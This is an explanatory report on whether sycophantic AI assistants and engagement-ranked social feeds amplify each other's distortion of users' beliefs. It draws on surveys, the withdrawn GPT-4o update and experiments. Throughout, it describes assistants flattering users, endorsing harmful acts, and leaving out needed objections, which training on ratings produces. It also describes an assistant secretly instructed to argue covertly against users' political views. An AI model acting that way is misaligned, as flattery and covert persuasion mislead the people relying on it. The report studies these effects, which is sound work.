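# Sycophantic AI Assistants and Engagement-Ranked Feeds: Do They Reinforce Each Other?

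## The two systems and the question

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A ranked feed is a stream of posts, on a service such as Facebook, X or TikTok, that software puts in order for each user. Many people now have both on the same phone. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily. One in five uses them for medical advice, and 13% use them for news.

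AI assistants tend to agree with their users, and feeds tend to show people more of what has already held their attention. Researchers worry that either tendency could leave people surer of an idea than they should be. People also ask assistants about things they saw in a feed, and post things they worked out with an assistant. The two systems might therefore reinforce each other, and together they might mislead people more than studies of each alone would suggest.

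### Assistants and sycophancy

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then uses preference training to make it produce answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses on several signals (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Because people often rate agreement highly, this can push a model toward agreeing.

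OpenAI wrote that account after a failed update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the merits warrant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea in AI research to Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term. A year later, Ethan Perez and colleagues observed language models repeating back a user's preferred answers and, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), feared that this would create echo chambers.

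Studies define sycophancy in quite different ways. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some researchers test whether a model accepts a false factual claim. Others test whether it sides with the user in a personal conflict, supports the user's politics, or fails to challenge how the user has framed a request for advice. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a sycophancy rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an automatic classifier that checked whether the model was willing to push back, hold a position under challenge, match praise to merit and speak frankly. The company reported sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to a 2026 passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The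 rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions that a sycophantic reply must meet together: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent judgment or needed correction. Warmth and well-founded agreement are therefore not sycophantic by themselves. A reply with no false statements can still be sycophantic if it leaves out the objection that the user most needed to hear.

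### Feeds, echo chambers and filter bubbles

Engagement ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share or dwell on them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes clicks, shares and likes as the usual target of social media ranking. A simple alternative is reverse-chronological order, which puts the newest post first. Engagement predictions don't assess whether a post is true, although a platform may add other rules that do.

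An echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own, whether by choice, by social ties or by ranking. A filter bubble is the part of an echo chamber that automated personalization produces, without any choice by the person. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the first term and the activist Eli Pariser the second, and writers have used them interchangeably since. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, use one term for both. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, keeps them apart. Separating them seems better, because if people create their own echo chambers by choosing whom to follow and what to read, a new ranking formula may do little to expose them to other views.

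Scholars disagree about how common echo chambers are, largely because they measure them differently. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that research on who connects with whom often supports the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and studies of people's wider media use tend to challenge it. The Reuters Institute review supports looking at people's wider media use. It defines an echo chamber as an enclosed space that magnifies messages and insulates them from rebuttal. Data from a single platform cannot show that enclosure, since someone with a very partisan Twitter feed may also watch the BBC. By this definition, studies estimate that 6 to 8% of the UK public are in partisan online news echo chambers. The review found no support for filter bubbles, since algorithmic selection generally led people to slightly more diverse news.

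Most of this evidence concerns political news, and it predates the wide use of AI assistants. An assistant is one more source in a person's media space, and it may either supply the missing rebuttal or repeat what the person already hears. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, argue that a chatbot can even be an echo chamber by itself. They write about delusions in people who use chatbots intensively, and they note that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the delusions. They describe the relation between a user and a feed as largely one-way, whereas with a chatbot the user shapes the replies turn by turn and the replies shape the user's beliefs. A ranked feed does respond to its user, but with more posts by other people.

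Experiments on feeds often measure polarization. Ideological polarization is growing distance between people's positions on issues, and affective polarization is growing dislike of people on the other political side. The two can change separately. According to the Reuters Institute, ideological polarization has declined in many countries over the long run, while affective polarization has risen in some. Both kinds are distinct from error, since two people may drift apart because one of them has learned something true.

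### Distortion, and an invented example

For both systems, the relevant sense of being misled is distortion, the gap between a person's confidence in a belief or plan and the confidence that the available evidence warrants. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim that the evidence makes 30% likely has a distortion of 60 percentage points, even if the claim turns out to be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) proposes that sycophancy widens this gap because a chatbot that leans toward agreement offers examples that fit what the user already thinks. These examples make the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

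In this invented case, Ruth has had migraines for years. During a particularly bad month, she starts taking a mineral supplement, and she has no migraines for the next six weeks. She believes the supplement cured her and plans to sell it under her own label. Her evidence is weak because migraines come and go, people usually try a remedy when things are at their worst, and a very bad month tends to be followed by a better one with or without a pill. Suppose her experience warrants 30% confidence that the supplement cured her, but she starts at 50%.

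In one round, Ruth sees a post by a stranger who credits the same mineral with ending her headaches, and she reads it to the end. She asks an assistant what it thinks of her discovery and her plan. It replies that six weeks without a migraine is remarkable, that many people are looking for relief, and that her story would make a strong brand. She writes a post, borrowing some of the assistant's phrases, and 200 people like it. The ranking system has now recorded her interest in the subject and shows her more posts about supplements. By the end of the week she is 75% sure, and her distortion has grown from 20 points to 45.

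Hardly anything that week was evidence about the supplement. The assistant had only Ruth's account. Its reply may not contain a false sentence, but it meets all three conditions for sycophancy because it leaves out the fact that migraines often stop for a while on their own. The people who liked her post were reacting to a good story, and the strangers in her feed had successes to report, since people whose headaches continued have less reason to write. But Ruth may well count the reply, the likes and the new posts as separate confirmations. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, mathematically model this kind of mistake, in which people and an AI each treat the other's opinion as independent evidence when it is partly their own opinion coming back.

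A coupling is any path by which the assistant's output changes what the feed does, or the reverse. Here the path runs through Ruth. Compounding also requires distortion to grow over repeated rounds because each round's output feeds the next. A single round isn't enough to show compounding, since Ruth might be at 95% in a month, or she might have a migraine on Tuesday and drop the idea.

The available surveys don't show how many people resemble her. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organization, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 31% use social media for health information at least monthly and 29% use AI tools for it that often. The AI figure was 17% two years earlier. The share of adults who use both could be anywhere from zero to 29%. The youngest adults rely more on social media and people aged 30 to 49 more on AI, so the audiences differ somewhat. Only 36% of those who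 use social media for health information follow up with a doctor most or all of the time.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about cases like Ruth's tend to run three claims together:

1. Both systems distort belief.
2. Their distortions add up in a person who uses both.
3. Each system makes the other's distortion larger.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose that a sycophantic assistant alone raises Ruth's confidence by 10 points and an engagement-ranked feed alone raises it by 5. If the distortions simply add up, the two together raise it by 15. If they raise it by 22, the extra 7 points are the interaction effect, the amount by which the joint effect of two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects:

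interaction effect = (effect of both) − (effect of the assistant alone) − (effect of the feed alone)

The interaction effect can also be negative. If the assistant persuaded people to reject some of what they had read in the feed, the joint effect might fall to 8, and the interaction effect would then be −7.

Evidence that each system distorts cannot settle the sign or size of that number. Pollution researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Mauderly and Samet (2008), in *Is There Evidence for Synergy Among Air Pollutants in Causing Health Effects?*, explain that a laboratory needs four groups: one exposed to neither pollutant, one to each alone, and one to both at the same doses. They also found that scientists use the word "synergy" loosely. Of 17 animal studies that a US government document listed as reporting synergy with ozone, only 14 had a design that could test for it,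 and 12 showed it. The equivalent test for Ruth's situation would randomly give people a sycophantic or neutral assistant and an engagement-ranked or chronological feed, then compare all four combinations.

Asbestos and smoking are a familiar example of a real interaction. Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, pooled case-control studies and found that, compared with people exposed to neither, the odds of lung cancer were 1.70 times as high with asbestos alone, 5.65 times with smoking alone and 8.70 times with both. Adding the separate increases to the baseline gives 1 + 0.70 + 4.65 = 6.35, so the two together do more harm than the sum. But multiplying the separate odds ratios gives 1.70 × 5.65, or about 9.6, so there is no extra harm on that scale.

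The same ambiguity affects confidence. Suppose Ruth is 50% confident in her belief, and the assistant and the feed each double her odds. Either one alone raises her confidence to 67%, and both together raise it to 80%. The combined increase of 30 percentage points is less than the sum of the separate increases, which is about 33, but in odds each system has the same effect as it would alone. A researcher has to choose the scale before looking at the data.

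Surveys are even weaker evidence of mutual amplification. KFF reports that people who use social media or AI chatbots for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. This could mean that using these sources leads people to believe false claims, or that people already drawn to such claims seek out these sources. The comparison also groups users of either source together, so it cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of using both.

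### Reading effect sizes and null results

Studies of belief use many different scales, so researchers often report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If confidence is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is 10 points and an effect of 0.1 is 2 points. An effect can also be expressed as the chance that a random person from the treated group scores higher than a random person from the control group. That chance is 50% with no effect, about 53% with an effect of 0.1, and about 64% with an effect of 0.5.

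Textbooks call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary, giving the example of a program that reliably reduces suicides by 0.1 standard deviations, which would not be trivial. An effect that recurs every day could also build up, or it could just as well fade overnight, and researchers cannot tell which from a single laboratory session.

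A study has a null result when it detects no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, stresses that this does not show there is no effect, because a small study may miss a real one. To address this, researchers can decide in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, recommend the same check and say researchers should call an effect "practically negligible" only if the data pass it.

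In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 23,377 US Facebook users around the 2020 election. For three months, they reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% of what some of these users saw. They found no measurable change in eight attitude measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, which would be 2.4 points on the confidence scale above. This is strong evidence against a large, quick benefit from such a change. The experiment did not test the effects of years of use, or of an increase in like-minded posts, which the researchers chose not to test for ethical reasons.

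An interaction between two systems is harder to detect than the effect of either one alone. *Studying additive interaction in a healthcare database*, an analysis of painkillers and heart attacks, cites a rule of thumb that the power to detect an interaction is about ten times lower than the power to detect a single effect. In a balanced four-group experiment, detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect of one system takes 16 times as many participants as detecting that average effect. A modest-sized experiment that found no interaction between assistants and feeds would therefore be weak evidence that none exists. The Facebook study was large, but it provides no evidence about this interaction because it ended nearly two years before ChatGPT came out.

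## How assistants learn to agree, and what this does to users

Assistants become sycophantic at least partly because of how companies train them, and in some experiments the extra agreement changes what users think and intend to do. The size of the change varies a great deal between experiments. Much of that variation comes from whether researchers compared the sycophantic assistant with a critical assistant, a neutral one or none at all.

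### How ratings turn into agreement

Preference training usually starts with comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can't judge every answer that a model will ever produce, so engineers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

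chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

These scores then stand in for human ratings when the company trains the assistant.

Suppose two possible replies to Ruth are equally clear and polite, but one calls her discovery remarkable and the other points out that migraines come and go. If raters choose the flattering reply 55% of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.2 in its favor. That seems harmless. But training doesn't simply reproduce the raters' 55%. It pushes the assistant toward whatever scores higher, and engineers hold it back with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the usual mathematics, the end result is:

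new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ weight of the penalty)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, an assistant that at first flattered Ruth half the time ends up flattering her 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. This can happen even if the raters are neither vain nor careless, because few of them can check a medical claim, and an answer that fits what they already believe will tend to look more accurate.

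*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) notes that researchers have traced sycophancy at least partly to preference data of this kind. Sycophancy isn't inevitable, though, because a strong enough reward for correctness would outweigh the gap.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 seems to have upset that balance. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

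Users give a thumbs-up within seconds of reading a reply about their own idea. Ruth would probably have given one to the assistant that praised her discovery, and she would be unlikely to go back and change it if her migraines returned in the spring. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

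OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old version. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. Two days after the rollout finished, staff were rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery until they could withdraw the update.

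An A/B test that measures approval will not catch a fault that users approve of. It is less clear how much of the fault came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that removed these ratings but kept the other changes.

### What one conversation does

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

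This appears to be a gap in percentage points. On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time, a difference of 48 points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

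The rates for advice questions and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side, and most replies took none. A typical model clearly approved or disapproved in its replies to only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The 87% therefore means that assistants usually side with the user when they take a clear side, not that they endorse nearly everything people propose.

Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested the effects. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. In two of them, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, as the person the forum had found at fault. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or a nonsycophantic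 model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did.

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

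These are differences between the sycophantic and nonsycophantic groups on seven-point scales. The effects in the real conflicts were smaller, but a full point is still a lot for one short chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one. Neither the tone of a reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to either judgment, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

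The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they misled partly by omission, as the reply to Ruth did. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so the results don't show how much of each difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, includes an experiment in which 1,099 people each had a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral model about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic model didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral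 one. These measures aren't the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that criticism caused part of the differences in the earlier experiments.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra conviction was distortion. In the imagined disputes, the forum had at least given a verdict, and the sycophantic replies moved people away from it. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may well have been right.

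Political opinions are a harder test of sycophancy's effects, because most people have already heard the arguments for their own side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked about gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no special instructions. A control group talked with the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

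*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small, well below the 10 points that the invented example allowed for the assistant's effect on Ruth. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

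The third experiment separated the effect of validating a user's view from the effect of supplying facts in its favor. When the chatbots offered facts, the sycophantic version left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable version did. When they offered only validation or disagreement, there was no such difference. Validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds outside politics, removing a chatbot's one-sided evidence would do more to limit extreme attitudes than removing its compliments.

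Even the small increase in certainty may not be reliable. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they ever raised it. Both studies found that a chatbot can make people less sure by challenging them, but it is doubtful that one can make people much surer of a political view they already hold.

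Nearly all of these effects come from models with special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested an ordinary chatbot. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and where the stock market is heading. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to the chatbot first.

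The ordinary chatbot was biased toward the user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. A second version, instructed to be more sycophantic, brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than if they had decided alone. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked for predictions, 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

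This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions things the person hadn't thought of. An assistant can favor Ruth's theory in most of its reply and still tell her that supplements can interact with prescription drugs. Such a reply might not loosen her belief, because it concerns her own health, whereas the people in this experiment had formed their leanings moments earlier, about problems somebody else had set. The experiment's chatbot also made people more confident in their decisions, including in tasks with no correct answer, where greater accuracy couldn't justify the added confidence.

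### What weeks of use do

If the effects of agreement build up over time, they should appear when people use the same assistant repeatedly. Ibrahim and her colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Three groups talked to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and a fourth used none. Each chatbot user had twelve conversations on topics the researchers chose because uncritical support would be risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

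Participants generally preferred to turn to friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic chatbot weakened this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with others (5.51 points against 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with them. Mostly they felt that the chatbot understood them nearly as well as the people in their lives did, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks.

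Their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session, and it didn't differ significantly from the neutral group's. There was also no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. This is evidence against compounding by an assistant alone, at least over three weeks.

However, compounding had little chance to occur in the trial, because participants picked a topic for each conversation from a list of 16 and the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ruth, by contrast, keeps returning to one idea, perhaps with an assistant that remembers her enthusiasm for it. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

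A shorter experiment in the same series suggests an indirect way for beliefs to harden. After a single conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through (by 0.26 standard deviations), and they expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. If they then don't talk to that friend, partner or relative, they miss hearing from the person most likely to object. Ibrahim and colleagues measured people's expectations, but not how many conversations they actually skipped.

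The longest of these experiments tested persuasion, using a chatbot that disagreed with its users. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users kept the normal assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

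Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The covert arguments would have changed about 1 vote in 100 (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, so the true figure could be zero), and the open conversation would have changed 21 in 100.

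The covert arguments failed partly because users rarely saw them. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. When it did come up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings to raise the topic were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

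The confidence interval for the main result ends at 0.069 standard deviations, or 1.4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. An assistant's occasional, restrained remarks about a political subject its users didn't raise are therefore unlikely to have moved average opinion by more than this small amount in two months. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

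The experiment doesn't set a limit on how much agreement can influence users, because agreement reaches them differently. A covert persuader has to wait for an opening, but Ruth brings up the supplement herself every time and asks what the assistant thinks. Disagreement also puts people on guard. Users in the experiment rated the covertly persuasive assistant as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it, whereas participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. The 21-point shift doesn't carry over to sycophancy either, because it came from sustained argument against what people believed, which probably gave them more new information than agreement would have.

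### What users choose and what companies supply

Companies have a reason to keep sycophancy if it brings users back. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and after using a sycophantic model they were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

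People don't always prefer more flattery, though. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Both findings can be true if people like some validation and ordinary assistants already give them about as much as they want. Preference training would then push models up to that level and keep them there. The studies aren't fully comparable, since someone describing a quarrel with a sister probably wants more sympathy than someone choosing an investment.

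The October 2026 version of the same study has the broadest recent comparison of models, covering the first replies of 102 other models from 17 companies to 60 standard opening messages. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This suggests that the typical assistant still gives noticeably more arguments for the side a user leans toward than against it, but that companies haven't been making the problem worse.

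Other recent figures measure different things. Anthropic's 9% rate for personal guidance is the share of conversations that a classifier judged sycophantic, so it might miss a mildly sycophantic reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5, but a model can be fair to both parties and still praise a bad plan. The endorsement rates of 51% and 47% in Cheng's study come from an older generation of models that included GPT-4o, so they should not be quoted as rates for late 2026.

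An assistant's willingness to agree also depends on how the user supports a claim. Iyer describes a 2025 test in which Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions. The models were most likely to accept a false claim when the challenge included a citation. These models are old now, but the finding matters for people who use both assistants and feeds, because a post in a feed can easily pair a false claim with an official-looking source.

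## Why agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner

Several mathematical models suggest that an agreeable assistant can make a user surer of a mistake even if she is neither vain nor careless. She can reason perfectly from what the assistant tells her and still end up confident and wrong if she is mistaken about how it chose what to tell her.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. A person multiplies the odds of the belief by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

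Suppose Ruth starts with the 30% confidence her experience warrants, or odds of 3 to 7. She picks a random migraine sufferer who has tried the supplement and finds that this person improved. If improvement is twice as likely when the supplement works, her odds rise to 6 to 7, or 46%. Suppose instead that an assistant looks for a success story because Ruth has told it what she believes. It could find one whether or not the supplement works, so the story should leave her at 30%. If she mistakes three such stories for random draws, she doubles her odds three times and reaches 77% through correct arithmetic, even if every story is true.

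### Examples that fit the hypothesis

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat sycophancy as biased sampling. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis, tells a chatbot about it and gets an example back. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the full range of real cases, and the user would gradually settle on the hypothesis that fits the truth best. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the examples that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true.

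Batista and Griffiths prove that when users don't know this, the chance of a user holding any particular hypothesis is, on average, the same after the conversation as before it, so the mix of beliefs across a large group doesn't change. Each person becomes surer of her first guess while the group gets no closer to the truth. A survey that asked people what they believed, but not how strongly, could therefore miss the harm.

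They tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants know that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and try to work it out. People usually test sets that match their current guess. In Wason's version the rule was "increasing numbers", so someone who guessed "increasing even numbers" and tried 8-10-12 would learn that it fitted and feel encouraged.

Batista and Griffiths used the rule "all three numbers are even". In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a set of three numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first set was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 chose the other two sets.

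| How the chatbot chose the sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

If a participant guessed "goes up by 2", for example, the set 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it. Both sets fit the true rule, so the chatbots could follow these instructions without giving a false example.

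The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random sets led to five times as many discoveries because they regularly contradicted guesses that were too narrow. A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants but not which sets to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples hindered participants more than the praise did.

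The confidence results are stronger than some of the discovery results, since the difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be due to chance. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well. Every sequence that fits a guess like "even numbers going up by 2" also fits the true rule, so examples chosen to fit the guess can never show that it is wrong. Most real beliefs are more likely to meet contrary evidence. Ruth's next migraine, for example, would count against her belief whatever the assistant told her.

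### A simulated conversation

Batista and Griffiths's experiment lasted about five minutes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain reports of people who became dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after talking to a chatbot at length. The Human Line Project had collected almost 300 such cases.

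Their simulated user wants to know the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes an answer, the more often she states it, so a user who is 70% sure of "yes" states "yes" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
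3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if the claim is false.
4. The user updates by Bayes's rule as if the reply were impartial. Since 60% is 1.5 times 40%, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favor of whichever answer the reply supports.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies in steps of 10 percentage points. They counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point. Reaching that level of certainty takes twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones.

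Almost nobody spiraled with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users did, because no real facts ever reached them and the conversation simply amplified one opinion or the other. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. The rules are simple enough to calculate roughly what they imply at the levels in between:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Approximate share of users who spiral |
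|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% |

False claims alone don't explain these rates. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a user nudged toward a false answer states it more often, and the sycophantic chatbot then agrees with it more often.

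This feedback also seems to occur in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes chat logs in which the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs far better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. That doesn't prove the chatbots caused the delusions, and such logs can't show how common this feedback is in ordinary conversations.

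The table is not a forecast for real users either. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70% as a rough estimate of real sycophancy, but they base it on tests by Fanous and colleagues, which used older models. Also, few real assistants would invent evidence whenever it suited the user.

### True statements and warned users

Stopping the assistant from saying anything false may only partly solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which of its two facts to report. Fewer users spiraled, but the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

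Restricting the chatbot to true facts falls short because it can still choose which ones to share. Suppose the user states the false answer. Only 40% of facts support it, but if the chatbot has two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the chatbot shares a supporting fact whenever it has one, the model's rules imply that about 15% of users spiral, compared with 50% when it can also make facts up.

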